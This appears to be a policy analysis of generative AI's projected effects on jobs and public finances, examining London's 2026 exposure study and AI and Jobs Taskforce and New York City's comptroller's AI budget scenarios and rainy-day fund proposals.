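A state that used the January 2019 map to decide where to prepare for the next decade would have chosen places like Toledo, Kokomo and Hickory and given little to San Jose, Washington or university towns, which are more exposed to generative AI. The map was a reasonable choice in 2019 because it was recent, detailed and based on the same understanding of automation as most other research. It was meant to last until 2030, but the ranking of large cities reversed after six years.

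The money might have been useful anyway. Workers in Toledo and Kokomo still faced older forms of automation, and Manning and Aguirre found that many of the office workers now exposed have savings and skills that make it easier to change jobs. It would have been a more serious error to leave San Jose and Washington without a plan because they were supposedly safe.

Some of the policies that Brookings recommended in 2019 did not depend on knowing which places were most exposed. It proposed a "Universal Adjustment Benefit" for every displaced worker, whether a programmer in San Jose or a machinist in Toledo. It also proposed support for vulnerable regional economies, which would have relied on the ranking to choose the places. A government that is unsure which places are exposed has a good reason to put more of its money into help for displaced workers wherever they live, and less into help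 for places chosen years ahead. It can also recalculate local exposure with several sets of scores every year or two, which takes little work because the local job counts are the same each time.

A state government also has to choose whether to focus on the share or the number of jobs at risk. GlobeSt's *University cities emerge as hidden hotspots for AI-driven displacement* (2026) reports that the areas with the highest percentage of jobs at risk in the Tufts index are often not those with the most jobs at risk. If a university town with 60,000 workers loses 6 percent of its jobs and a large city with 2 million workers loses 3 percent, the town loses 3,600 jobs and the city loses 60,000. The city needs more training places, but the town may need more help per person because laid-off workers there have fewer other employers nearby.

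Places with low exposure may instead miss the productivity gains, as Brookings and Indeed both point out. In *AI and American Dynamism* (2025), Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that this could happen because people in cities full of AI users learn from each other, entrepreneurs prefer to start companies where workers know the technology, and skilled young people then leave other areas to join them. On this view, a rural county could avoid redundancies and still become poorer relative to the cities.

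This argument rests mostly on how earlier technologies spread, but the OECD has some evidence for it. Between 2011 and 2019, productivity grew an extra 1.1 percent a year, or 5.6 percent over five years, in regions whose share of jobs at risk from older automation was 10 percent higher than in others in the same country. Regions with more jobs at risk did not, on average, have slower job growth. Of the 42 regions where employment fell, only 11 lost more jobs in high-risk occupations than in others. If generative AI follows the same pattern, the gains will go mainly to San Jose, London and Stockholm. Places like Toledo and Cauca would still benefit from cheaper software and professional services, though probably less.

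Orrell recommends AI training in these places' schools, businesses, local governments and community colleges. The 2019 plans for Toledo or Kokomo would have concentrated on workers whom machines might replace. In 2026 the same places also need to help small firms and public offices use AI, which requires a different kind of programme and different teachers.

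## London's 2026 exposure study and AI and Jobs Taskforce

In 2014 Deloitte found a larger share of low-risk jobs in London than in any other UK region. By 2026 London was the UK region most exposed to generative AI. That January, Mayor Sadiq Khan warned of mass unemployment in his annual Mansion House speech. According to Computer Weekly's *Mayor of London Sadiq Khan calls for urgent action*, Khan said AI would do immense damage to the capital without urgent action, and announced a taskforce on AI and the future of work, along with free AI training for Londoners.

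City Hall, the mayor's administration, published its estimate of London's exposure in April, three months after the warning. It never followed the warning with a forecast of unemployment. The taskforce started work around April and reported in July, when Khan accepted all its recommendations.

### How City Hall scored London's jobs

The April estimate comes from the working paper by Dwan-O'Reilly of GLA Economics, City Hall's team of economists. The estimate uses scores that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published in 2025.

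The ILO started with almost 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, which follows the international classification of jobs. About 1,640 workers gave some 52,560 ratings of how far generative AI could automate tasks like these. Experts checked the ratings, and two language models then extended them to the full list. Workers and experts judged tasks as people do them in real workplaces, which tends to give lower scores than comparing AI's abilities with human abilities in general.

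The ILO then describes each occupation with two numbers, the average of its task scores and how much they vary. Suppose two jobs have five tasks each, scoring 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 in the first job and 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 in the second. Both jobs average 0.66, but the second includes two tasks that still need a person. The ILO therefore treats the first job as easier to automate and the second as one where AI is more likely to help the worker.

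Dwan-O'Reilly converted the ILO's occupations to UK ones and counted how many people worked in each in London from 2022 to 2024. The ILO's two numbers sort the occupations into four levels of exposure, with a fifth group for jobs that generative AI barely affects. The worker numbers in the last three rows of the table are calculated from the shares.

| Group | Task scores | Examples | Share of London workers (%) | Workers |
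|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | High, with little variation | Clerical staff, bookkeepers, brokers | 6.0 | 313,000 |
| Level 3 | Above moderate, with high variation | Software developers, accountants, economists | 14.3 | 748,000 |
| Level 2 | Moderate, with high variation | Management consultants, marketing professionals | 18.6 | About 970,000 |
| Level 1 | Low, with high variation | Sales assistants, laboratory technicians | 6.7 | About 350,000 |
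| Limited exposure | Low, with low to moderate variation | Carpenters, care workers, primary school teachers | 54.3 | About 2.8 million |

At least 46 percent of London's workers, almost 2.4 million people, are in exposed occupations, compared with 38 percent across the UK. This headline figure includes everyone from exposure Level 1 upwards, even sales assistants, whose jobs still consist mostly of tasks that generative AI cannot do. Levels 3 and 4 together account for 20 percent of workers, and Level 4 alone for 6 percent. These two smaller figures are more useful for estimating how many people might need retraining soon, while the 46 percent figure is a better guide to how many will need to learn to use AI tools.

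Like IAB in Germany, the ILO gives every task equal weight. If the three exposed tasks in the second invented job took up nine-tenths of the week, the job would be much closer to automation than its average suggests.

### Who works in the exposed jobs

Administrative staff make up almost 90 percent of Level 4. Of London's administrative workers, 61 percent are in Level 4 and 27 percent are in Level 3. Much of their work is email, scheduling, data entry and summaries, which generative AI handles well. Women hold almost 60 percent of Level 4 jobs but 45 percent of all jobs in London.

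Professionals are the largest group of exposed workers, and most are in Levels 2 and 3. In both finance and information technology, 77 percent of workers are in exposed occupations, but finance has more in the highest levels, with 35 percent in Level 3 and 11 percent in Level 4. Low-exposure industries also have back offices, and health care and education together employ almost 43,000 Level 4 workers, 14 percent of the total. A programme aimed only at banks and law firms would miss them.

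Exposure falls with age, from 52 percent of workers aged 16 to 29 to 39 percent of those aged 50 and over. Younger Londoners are more likely to have degrees and office jobs, and many start out in administrative roles that lead to professional ones. Dwan-O'Reilly points out that losing these entry-level roles could later leave fewer experienced staff, even for senior roles that AI does not threaten directly.

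### Scores from early 2025

The ILO's scores describe what generative AI could do in early 2025, which is one reason to treat 46 percent as a minimum. Dwan-O'Reilly argues that later advances are more likely to change the scale and speed of the effects than the ranking of the most exposed occupations and industries.

That is a reasonable assumption for broad groups. Clerical work has been at or near the top of most rankings since 2013, and nothing since early 2025 suggests that care workers are more exposed than bookkeepers. The assumption is less safe within office work, where newer scores rate some occupations very differently, as Mouchel and colleagues found with paralegals. For London, the differences in exposure among accountants, lawyers and marketing staff matter more than the gap between those groups and carpenters.

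The level of exposure has probably changed more. By December 2026 the scores were nearly two years old, and AI agents had made most of their improvement on paid freelance projects after the ILO's raters finished. The line between Levels 3 and 4 depends on whether some tasks in a job still need a person. If agents have since learned to do those tasks, software developers or financial analysts could now belong in Level 4, which would then be several times larger than 313,000. City Hall has not published an updated count.

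### What firms were doing in early 2026

Dwan-O'Reilly also compared the scores with evidence of adoption. In a regular survey by the Office for National Statistics, 26 percent of UK businesses said they used AI in March 2026, up from 9 percent in late 2023. With firms that were unsure included, the figures were 35 and 16 percent.

About 5 percent of the firms using AI said it had enabled them to cut headcount, and 51 percent reported no net change. Another 11 percent said that automating or replacing roles was part of their plans. Since at most roughly a third of firms used AI, fewer than 2 percent of all UK businesses had cut jobs because of it. These figures are for the whole country because the survey cannot give reliable ones for London, where adoption is probably higher.

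Job adverts pointed in the same direction as the scores, but less strongly. Adverts for more exposed occupations had fallen further below their 2019 level than those for other jobs. Demand picked up for most groups between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but Level 4 recovered least. Dwan-O'Reilly does not confidently attribute this to AI, because the technology and professional services sectors were also slowing for other reasons.

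The study relied heavily on job adverts because the official national survey's annual estimates for individual occupations are too uncertain to show much change from year to year. Adverts provide quicker evidence, but they don't cover people already in a job, promotions or moves within a firm.

### How "exposed" became "at risk"

City Hall said repeatedly that exposure is not a forecast of job losses, but news coverage was less careful. When the working paper came out, Euronews (2026) described Level 4 as the "highest-risk category". *Young Londoners 'highly exposed' to risk of AI taking jobs* (Jaffer, 2026) combined exposure and job losses in its headline. It was published in November, after members of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, heard evidence on young people and AI. The warning to Assembly members was narrower, that AI in legal services, marketing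 and consulting could make it harder for young people to find entry-level jobs.

The link that journalists drew also appears in the working paper's summary, which says that routine administrative staff "face the highest levels of exposure and risk of AI automation". City Hall's wording also became stronger. In April it said that AI could automate "a share" of the tasks in London's exposed jobs. In July, GLA Economics' *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor’s AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026) called it "a significant share". The later wording is wrong for the roughly 350,000 workers in Level 1, whose exposure is low by definition. A headline limited to Levels 3 and 4 would have been more accurate and harder to misread.

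### The taskforce and its evidence

On 28 April the Mayor of London confirmed Martha Lane-Fox, co-founder of the travel site lastminute.com, as chair of the taskforce. Its eight members included officials from two union bodies, a co-founder of the AI company Faculty, the finance chief of the City of London Corporation and the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The taskforce's role was only to advise the mayor, according to IFOW's *AI and Jobs Taskforce*.

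The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) is a British research organisation, separate from the Institute for the Future, which ran California's commission. City Hall gave IFOW a grant to carry out research for the taskforce, as described in the Greater London Authority's *DD2806 Contribution to the Institute for the Future of Work's research*. IFOW's founding director, Anna Thomas, was the taskforce's deputy chair. IFOW therefore produced much of the new evidence and helped decide what followed from it, much as McKinsey's researchers supplied figures to a commission that their own director co-chaired in California.

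The taskforce had about three months, during which City Hall consulted 182 people from 144 organisations, and IFOW surveyed employers and studied creative work, professional services and transport in detail. City Hall also surveyed 1,227 Londoners online, of whom 74 percent were concerned about job losses in certain industries and 83 percent had used AI in the past six months. These results are unweighted, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to take part.

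The public had little chance to shape the recommendations. The Greater London Authority's *ADD2853 London AI and Jobs Taskforce* set aside up to £60,000 for a workshop with Londoners, scheduled for July, the month the taskforce reported. The 43 attendees commented on an early-warning system that had already been proposed. They supported it if it was public and covered people often missing from official data, such as carers, migrants and the self-employed.

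### Adding adaptive capacity

IFOW's main addition to City Hall's estimate was a measure of how well exposed workers could move to other jobs. It follows the same idea as Manning and Aguirre's index for the United States. The measure rates each occupation on its workers' access to a financial buffer, their transferable skills, the availability of other jobs in the local labour market, and the age profile of the workforce. IFOW then compares this rating with the occupation's exposure to AI.

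GLA Economics reports that just over half of London's employment is in occupations with relatively high exposure to AI and above-average adaptive capacity. Many of these workers are professionals with higher incomes, useful skills and access to a large job market. Around 600,000 Londoners are in occupations with higher exposure and lower capacity to adapt. They are mostly clerical and administrative staff, are disproportionately women, and tend to earn less than the London median. GLA Economics stresses that the 600,000 figure is not a forecast of job losses.

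The two sets of figures do not match. Half of London's 5.2 million workers is 2.6 million, and adding the 600,000 gives at least 3.2 million people in relatively exposed jobs, well above City Hall's 2.4 million. IFOW must have used a lower cut-off or different exposure scores. The 600,000 are therefore not a quarter of the 2.4 million, and a planner should not subtract one from the other. GLA Economics' summary does not explain how IFOW weighted the four factors or where it set its cut-offs, and IFOW had not yet published its full analysis in July.

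Even so, the 600,000 is the study's most useful number. The 46 percent includes many well-paid consultants who could find other work without help from City Hall. A city with a limited training budget could start with the smaller group, which is clerical, lower-paid and largely female, similar to the group that Manning and Aguirre found in the United States.

The measure is likely to be too optimistic if AI spreads quickly. One of its four factors is the number of alternative jobs nearby in the current labour market. A payroll clerk may look adaptable because London has many openings for bookkeepers and office administrators, but those jobs are exposed too. If employers cut hiring for all of them in the same year, those alternatives would disappear when the clerk needed them. Dwan-O'Reilly makes a similar point about clerical workers when AI affects neighbouring occupations in the same way.

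A measure based on generative AI can miss risks to transport workers. Drivers and other transport workers have relatively low exposure because their jobs are physical, so most are outside the 600,000. But IFOW found that they have fewer transferable skills and fewer alternative jobs than average. GLA Economics concludes that transport is among the most vulnerable of the sectors examined, though driverless vehicles would probably take longer than chatbots to affect jobs. To plan for the effects of driverless vehicles, London would need a separate estimate that covers robotics as well as language models.

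### What employers reported

IFOW's survey of employers found little sign of the mass unemployment that Khan had warned of. About 60 percent of organisations reported substantial use of approved generative AI tools. Around 40 percent reported higher output, a similar share reported no change, and about a fifth reported a fall. Entry-level hiring was broadly stable, and firms that had adopted AI were not clearly more likely to have cut junior recruitment. Among firms that reported a change in entry-level roles, more had created them than removed them.

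The survey is a limited test of January's warning. Khan was describing what might happen without action, while employers were describing the first half of 2026. GLA Economics does not give the number of firms surveyed or say how those firms measured output, and managers who have just bought a new system may not be neutral judges of it. A fifth reporting lower output is still surprising. It could reflect the time staff spend learning new tools and checking results, since 47 percent of respondents to City Hall's survey of Londoners said AI had given them extra work checking what it produced.

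Participants in City Hall's consultations described a "hidden labour market contraction", in which firms freeze recruitment instead of making people redundant. IFOW's survey asked about hiring but did not detect this. One explanation is that firms were hiring less because the economy was weak, and some participants blamed AI. Another is that the employers at the consultations, which included large banks and consultancies, were further ahead with AI than those in the survey.

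IFOW's stronger evidence is about what happens after people are hired. Many law and finance firms employ large numbers of juniors to do research, drafting and document review for senior staff. AI can do part of this work, and advanced models have raised productivity on specific legal tasks by 50 to 130 percent. Firms may need fewer hours from juniors, and those who remain get less practice and feedback. IFOW found that routes from junior and support roles into established professional work appeared to be narrowing in every sector it examined.

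Freelancers may already be losing work. IFOW found that some graphic designers, writers and photographers were getting fewer commissions and lower fees. It also found signs that legal and accounting work on online freelance platforms was moving to South Asia faster than before. These changes don't cause redundancies, so monitoring only payrolls would miss them.

When the taskforce reported, Thomas said that "the first rung of the career ladder is narrowing". Her statement goes further than her institute's survey, which found more firms adding entry-level roles than removing them. The two are consistent only if "the first rung" means what juniors learn and whether they are promoted, which is how GLA Economics describes the risk. Newspaper readers would probably take the quotation to mean fewer jobs for school-leavers and graduates.

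Khan's tone had become calmer by July. In the Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026), he complained that some people thought AI would solve everything while others predicted mass unemployment, and said, "Neither view helps Londoners prepare for the future." The taskforce's evidence supported this position for 2026. It did not include scenarios for faster adoption, although the April working paper had suggested scenario analysis as a next step.

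### Three recommendations

The taskforce recommended a London AI Early Action System to detect changes in the job market before they become a crisis. It would combine official statistics with job adverts, information from employers and local evidence. IFOW suggested organising the system around how roles lead to other roles. Its approach sorts jobs into gateway roles that open up many careers, transition roles whose skills help people move to related work, recombined roles where new mixtures of tasks are forming, and anchor roles that support essential services. The system could then flag a gateway role that stopped leading to better-paid jobs, even if the number of people in it had not changed.

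This fits the London evidence better than an unemployment tracker such as California's, because the early changes IFOW found were in tasks, fees and promotions. It is harder to run, since no official survey measures whether a trainee solicitor gets enough practice at drafting. City Hall and GLA Economics do not say which results would lead to which responses, such as how far clerical job adverts would have to fall before the city opened more retraining places. Without such thresholds, officials could spend months debating whether a change was real, as they already can with existing data.

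The second recommendation was a London AI at Work Partnership, which would bring employers, workers, unions and colleges together to redesign jobs. It responds to the finding that firms with the same tools can choose to cut roles or widen them. But City Hall cannot require a bank to consult its staff, so the partnership would depend on persuasion. In the survey of Londoners, 44 percent of employees said their employer had not consulted them before making decisions about AI.

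The third was a London Future Ready Guarantee, under which young people would work on real business problems with employers and gain recognition for skills such as judgement and communication alongside their qualifications. Despite the name, neither City Hall nor GLA Economics describes it as a promise of a job or a training place. Its value to a school-leaver would depend on whether employers accept the recognition when they hire.

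A steering committee at BusinessLDN, a lobby group for London employers, had been studying how AI affects jobs, including who pays for retraining, and shared its findings with the taskforce (BusinessLDN, 2026). In its recommendations, the taskforce expects employers to invest in their workers as well as in technology, and City Hall to align its existing skills and business support behind them. The measures are voluntary, so employers had little reason to object. BusinessLDN welcomed the report and said that its focus on skills, better data and work with employers reflected many of the group's own proposals.

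### What the £30 million buys

City Hall presented the mayor's response as a £30 million investment. It consists of £18 million announced with the report and £12 million announced a month earlier to help small and medium-sized firms use AI.

| Programme | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Young Londoners | £10.5 million | Two more years of an existing programme, for about 6,000 young people outside work, education and training |
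| London Careers Programme | £7.3 million | Continuing and expanding careers advice in about 725 schools and colleges |
| AI adoption in small and medium-sized firms | £12 million | Help with using AI to grow |

The first programme has about £1,750 for each young person and the second about £10,000 for each school or college. Both may be worth funding, but most of the £18 million continues existing programmes. City Hall did not say that any of the £30 million would pay for the early action system or the guarantee. IFOW's *Mayor of London accepts all AI and Jobs Taskforce recommendations* calls the result a "replicable model of research-to-impact", but the research had little visible influence on where the money went.

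None of the three programmes is designed for the 600,000 clerical and administrative workers whom IFOW identified as exposed and less able to adapt. Most already have jobs, so they are not eligible for help aimed at unemployed young people, and careers advice in schools will not reach them. Some may benefit if their small employer uses AI to grow. City Hall said it would expand AI training for Londoners, and London could redirect the adult education funding it controls towards these workers without waiting for new money. But City Hall announced almost nothing specifically for them, although it had a reasonable estimate of who was most vulnerable.

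### The powers London asked for

The taskforce also advised Khan to ask the national government for more powers, and Khan requested a meeting with Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. London wanted more freedom over skills spending, a trial of "AI Transition Incentives" for employers that invest in helping staff adapt, and more flexibility over finance and policy. It also asked to keep and reinvest a share of the public money saved when its programmes get people into work.

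Granting the request to keep savings would address a basic problem for any city that pays for retraining. Suppose London spends £2,000 to help a redundant clerk find a new job, and the clerk would otherwise have claimed £6,000 in benefits. The national government saves the £6,000, but London bears the cost. If London kept a third of the saving, it would recover its £2,000 and could afford to help more people when job losses rose. The Treasury would probably want good evidence that the clerk would not have found work anyway, which is difficult to prove.

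Taxation, welfare and employment law were outside the taskforce's remit or the city's powers, which left gaps in both the evidence and the recommendations. John Amaechi, a psychologist on the taskforce, wrote in *The Performance Case for Being Human* that a firm's restructuring affects the local tax base and the high street. GLA Economics' summary of the evidence does not estimate how much revenue London's public services would lose if well-paid office jobs disappeared.

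### Where things stood in December 2026

The mayor's July announcement set no launch dates for the three recommendations, and by early December there was no clear public evidence that the early action system, the partnership or the guarantee had started. The money for young people and careers advice was easier to use because the programmes already existed. *Can London get the best of AI* (Wright, 2026) reports that in November the mayor's policy chief was still setting out AI's potential and challenges for the city at a conference held by the think tank Centre for London.

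The London Assembly's economy committee had meanwhile widened an investigation into youth unemployment to consider the role of AI (London Assembly, *The impact of AI on youth unemployment*, 2026). *Impact of AI on London job opportunities 'uncertain'* (Cracknell, 2026) reports that witnesses told Assembly members entry-level vacancies in London had fallen, but also that the city was "well positioned to reap the benefits" of AI. Nearly a year after Khan's speech, the Assembly still had to ask witnesses whether AI was reducing entry-level hiring, a question that the early action system is meant to help answer.

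## New York City's 2026 budget scenarios

In May 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, published an estimate of how AI could affect the city's tax revenue, which London's taskforce had not done for its city. The comptroller is the city's elected chief financial officer, but the mayor and City Council write the budget. Levine's office described five scenarios for AI's effect on the economy up to 2030, gave each a probability, and estimated the effect on the city's jobs, wages and taxes. In the three bad scenarios, which have a combined probability of 50 percent, the city would collect $5.5 billion to $14 billion less than if AI spread gradually.

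Levine used these figures to argue for a much larger rainy-day fund. In November voters approved a lower target than he had proposed, and city officials have until May 2027 to write the rules for paying into the fund.

### From the national economy to the city's taxes

The New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026) starts from four scenarios for the US economy by Moody's Analytics, an economic forecasting company. The Comptroller's economists added a fifth scenario and ran the national figures from all five through their own models of the city's economy.

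In the baseline scenario, the AI-Empowered Economy, AI gradually replaces some jobs and improves others. In AI Falls Flat, investors decide that companies have spent too much on data centres. Share prices fall by nearly 35 percent, and the country loses almost 3.3 million private-sector jobs in a brief recession but regains them by the end of 2028. In Job Replacement, firms adopt AI faster than expected and profits rise at first, but the country loses 1.4 million jobs and employment starts to recover only in late 2028. The Productivity Boon resembles the internet boom of the late 1990s, with rapid growth in productivity and pay.

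Levine's office added the AI Shockwave scenario, in which AI replaces routine work in finance, law, customer service and administration faster than displaced workers can find other jobs. In this scenario, the country loses 5.4 million private-sector jobs by mid-2028, almost 2 million of them in office industries.

| Scenario | Probability (%) | Private-sector jobs in the city | Tax revenue up to fiscal 2030, against baseline ($ billion) |
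|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Empowered Economy | 35 | Baseline, with about 52,000 new jobs a year | Baseline |
| AI Falls Flat | 25 | 135,000 below baseline in late 2027, level with it by 2030 | −9 |
| Job Replacement | 20 | 96,000 below baseline in 2030 | −5.5 |
| Productivity Boon | 15 | 28,000 above baseline in 2030 | +8 |
| AI Shockwave | 5 | 259,000 below baseline in early 2029 | −14 |

The scenarios start from the national economy and do not use an estimate of local exposure to AI. Levine's office wrote that no American city is more exposed to AI than New York, but it did not calculate a score, and Indeed's ranking of job adverts puts at least five metropolitan areas higher. Starting from the national economy helps a finance department because the scenarios include dates and dollar figures, which an exposure score lacks. They also include the stock market, which counts of exposed tasks leave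 out and which matters a great deal to a city that taxes Wall Street.

The main disadvantage of the scenarios is that they divide jobs only into broad groups of industries, so a training agency can't use them to decide whom to help. They also depend on how the city's economy has followed the national one in the past, which can give odd results. In Job Replacement, AI replaces routine office work, yet only 30,500 of the 96,000 missing jobs are in office industries. Office employment falls by 9,000 in 2026 and then grows by 24,300 in 2027, slightly faster than in the baseline. That is surprisingly mild for a city where more than a million people commute to Manhattan's office towers. An estimate built up from local occupations, like London's, would have given the economists a check on this result. The Shockwave scenario partly makes up for this, since office industries account for nearly three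 in five of the jobs the city loses in its worst year.

### Why the Shockwave gap reaches 259,000 jobs

In the Shockwave scenario, New York's private sector loses about 111,000 jobs in 2027, its worst year. Employment later falls 259,000 below the baseline, a gap that includes jobs the city would have gained if AI had spread gradually.

Private employment in the Shockwave scenario grows by 13,800 in 2026, then falls by 111,100 in 2027 and 11,800 in 2028, leaving the city with 109,100 fewer private jobs than at the end of 2025. In the baseline, it grows by 42,000, 52,800 and 54,100 in those years, a total of 148,900. The gap between the two scenarios is 258,000 jobs at the end of 2028 and peaks at 259,000 a few months later. More than half of the gap consists of jobs that employers never create, so much of the harm would fall on people looking for a first job or trying to change jobs, unlike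 in a mass redundancy.

The gap then barely closes because employment grows only slightly faster than in the baseline, by 58,600 jobs in 2029 and 64,000 in 2030. At the end of the decade, the city is still about 247,000 jobs short. The peak gap is roughly 6 percent of the city's current private-sector jobs, which number about 4.3 million. That total is implied by growth of 52,000 jobs a year, or 1.2 percent.

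### Why disappointing AI costs the budget more than job replacement

The city loses $9 billion in tax revenue in the AI Falls Flat scenario and $5.5 billion in the Job Replacement scenario, although Falls Flat does less lasting damage to employment. Wages explain little of the difference in revenue, since by 2030 they are about 2 percent below the baseline in Falls Flat and about 2.5 percent below it in Job Replacement.

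The securities industry accounts for most of the difference between the scenarios. Between 2026 and 2030, it earns $52 billion less in Falls Flat than in the baseline, and $14 billion more in Job Replacement. In Falls Flat, share prices collapse along with bonuses and trading profits, so the city collects less from its taxes on personal and business income. In Job Replacement, firms replace workers with software, so personal income tax revenue falls, but business tax revenue holds up because profit margins are higher.

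The scenarios also differ in timing. The next table shows each scenario's yearly tax revenue minus the baseline. New York's fiscal year runs from July to June, so fiscal 2027 began in July 2026.

| Fiscal year | AI Falls Flat ($ billion) | Job Replacement ($ billion) | Productivity Boon ($ billion) | AI Shockwave ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 2027 | −4.2 | −0.1 | +1.3 | −1.1 |
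| 2028 | −2.7 | −1.1 | +2.0 | −3.8 |
| 2029 | −1.2 | −2.1 | +2.4 | −5.0 |
| 2030 | −0.6 | −2.2 | +2.4 | −4.5 |
| Total | −8.9 | −5.5 | +8.2 | −14.4 |

In Falls Flat, almost half of the loss comes in one year, and revenue has nearly recovered by 2030. In Job Replacement, the loss is still growing in 2030. If yearly losses stayed at their 2030 size, the total loss in Job Replacement would exceed that in Falls Flat by fiscal 2033, so the ranking of the two scenarios depends on the period counted.

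The Job Replacement scenario also shows that tax revenue is a poor measure of harm to residents. In fiscal 2027 the city would collect almost exactly the baseline amount, even though employment would be on course to fall more than 80,000 jobs below the baseline by the end of calendar 2027. The displacement would not be visible in tax receipts until 2028.

### The average loss and the rainy-day fund

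Each scenario has a probability, so the expected loss is the sum of the four gaps, each multiplied by its probability:

0.25 × (−9) + 0.20 × (−5.5) + 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × (−14) = −2.85

This comes to about $2.9 billion over four fiscal years, or 1.5 percent of the taxes the economists modelled. The city could absorb that, because it expected to end fiscal 2026 with $7.2 billion in reserve, equal to 8.5 percent of that year's tax revenue. Of this, $2.0 billion would be in the rainy-day fund (officially the Revenue Stabilization Fund) and $5.2 billion in a trust for retired workers' health care, which past administrations have used as a second rainy-day fund.

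Levine wants the rainy-day fund to hold 16 percent of tax revenue, which is $13.5 billion on the $84.4 billion expected in fiscal 2026. That is far more than the city would need in the average case, but planning for a bad case is reasonable because the extra money from a Productivity Boon would not exist in a Shockwave. Levine's office first proposed the target in April, a month before the AI scenarios, after finding that the city's cumulative revenue losses in past downturns had reached 16 percent. The target happens to be close to the Shockwave loss.

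The table compares several reserve sizes with the losses up to fiscal 2030. The 12 percent reserve is the target that voters approved in November.

| Reserve | Share of fiscal 2026 tax revenue (%) | Amount ($ billion) | Losses it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy-day fund alone | 2.4 | 2.0 | None of the three |
| Fund and health trust | 8.5 | 7.2 | Job Replacement |
| Levine's proposed minimum | 10 | 8.4 | Job Replacement |
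| Voters' target | 12 | 10.1 | Job Replacement and Falls Flat |
| Levine's proposed target | 16 | 13.5 | Both of these, and nearly all of the Shockwave |

The report's probabilities imply a 30 percent chance of a scenario in which existing reserves would be too small (Falls Flat or the Shockwave). Raising reserves to 12 percent would cut that chance to 5 percent. Going from 12 to 16 percent would cost another $3.4 billion and protect only against the Shockwave, but it may still be worth paying for if the Shockwave is more likely than the report's 5 percent estimate.

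Building such a fund would take a long time. Under Comptroller Levine's own formula, the city would have deposited $854 million this year, when tax revenue was strong (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of NYC Comptroller Levine City Council Finance Committee Hearing*). At that rate, the rainy-day fund alone would need more than 13 years to reach $13.5 billion, but the worst losses in the scenarios come between 2027 and 2029.

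Levine's office already projects an $8.8 billion budget gap in fiscal 2028, under a baseline with no recession or AI shock. The Shockwave would reduce that year's revenue by $3.8 billion. If the two simply add up, the $12.6 billion gap would use almost all of a full 16 percent fund in one year. The fund is much better suited to a temporary loss, such as Falls Flat, than to a lasting one like the Shockwave, in which the city would still collect $4.5 billion less in 2030. Even a full fund would only give displaced workers more time, and they would still need help finding jobs.

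### Where the probabilities come from

By attaching probabilities, Levine's office turned its scenarios into something closer to a forecast, and the probabilities are the weakest part of it.

Moody's Analytics set most of the scenarios by judgement. It averaged the estimates of seven of its authors and Claude, as Levine explained to reporters in City & State's *Levine: AI is a ‘New York story’*. Claude's estimate counts for an eighth of the average, so if it differed from the human average by 16 percentage points, the result would move by only 2 points.

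The slides for Moody's Analytics' *Macroeconomic Consequences of AI* (2026) put the probability of the job-loss scenario at 20 percent in one place and 15 percent in another, and the probability of the baseline at 45 percent. Levine's office started from 20 percent for job loss and 40 percent for the baseline. In the Falls Flat scenario, share prices fall by 25 percent in the slides and by nearly 35 percent in the city's report.

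Levine's office moved 5 percentage points from the baseline to the Shockwave because AI investment and computing use had grown so quickly since the start of the year. The office compared the Shockwave with the worse outcomes in a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The survey, which closed in February 2026, covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. AI agents have since become far better at completing paid freelance work, so 5 percent now looks low.

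If the Shockwave were 10 percentage points more likely and the baseline 10 points less likely, the average loss would rise from $2.9 billion to $4.3 billion, which the existing reserves would still cover. The case for a larger fund would be stronger, however, because the chance of needing one would triple.

Another weakness is that AI Falls Flat and Job Replacement are separate scenarios, although both could happen at once. Shares in AI companies could collapse while the technology kept improving and firms kept cutting staff. Levine made this point himself in September in *NYC Is Not Ready for the AI That's Already Here*. Adding the losses from the two scenarios gives $14.5 billion, about the same as the loss in the Shockwave scenario, which does include a fall in share prices. A combination of two fairly likely events should probably be given more than a 5 percent chance.

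### What the scenarios leave out

The economists drew up the scenarios before the war in Iran. They warned that oil price shocks have often come before recessions, but did not adjust the figures. In *The Economic Outlook*, Zandi (2026), the chief economist of Moody's Analytics, put the chance of a US recession within 12 months at 40 percent, based on March data. By April, inflation in New York had reached 4.6 percent, and petrol cost 34 percent more than a year earlier. If the city had both an oil shock and a fall in AI shares, it would do worse than in the Falls Flat scenario.

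The scenarios also cover only about half of the city's tax revenue, $43.6 billion of the $84.4 billion for fiscal 2026. They include taxes on personal and business income, sales, and property transactions. They exclude the annual property tax because it responds to the economy with a delay. That is sensible for a short recession but less so for the Shockwave, in which office employment is still 145,000 below the baseline in 2030. By then, landlords would have had years to lose tenants, and lower office values would have started to reduce property tax bills. The loss in the Shockwave is therefore probably larger than $14 billion.

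The economists also did not model people leaving the city. If well-paid workers lose their jobs and move away, New York loses their income tax even after hiring recovers.

The scenarios also leave out spending, which could rise as revenue fell. Levine's office said that the city might need to offer emergency support or retraining if many people lost their jobs, but it did not estimate the cost. The city's pension funds, worth almost a third of a trillion dollars, hold investments throughout the AI industry, and a market crash could force the city to pay more into them. Levine also expects AI agents to file more permit applications, legal claims and records requests than city offices can handle.

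Finally, the report does not specify which data would show that the city had entered a given scenario, or which services the mayor should protect first. Officials know how much money the city might lose, but they would have to decide how to respond during the crisis.

### Which path has the city followed so far?

The data for 2026 do not closely fit any of the scenarios. In June Levine told the Council that private-sector job creation had essentially stopped, and that the private sector outside education and health care had lost nearly 6,000 jobs since January. In September he wrote that job growth had stopped but layoffs had not risen significantly. For all of 2026, the scenarios range from a loss of 52,500 jobs in Falls Flat to a gain of 42,000 in the baseline. A year of no growth would fall between Job Replacement (a loss of 13,600) and the Shockwave (a gain of 13,800).

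Levine's June forecast put Wall Street's 2026 profits at $54 billion, below the previous year's record of $65 billion. The forecast is above the $51.6 billion in the baseline and below the $56.2 billion in Job Replacement. The combination of weak hiring and strong profits most closely matches Job Replacement.

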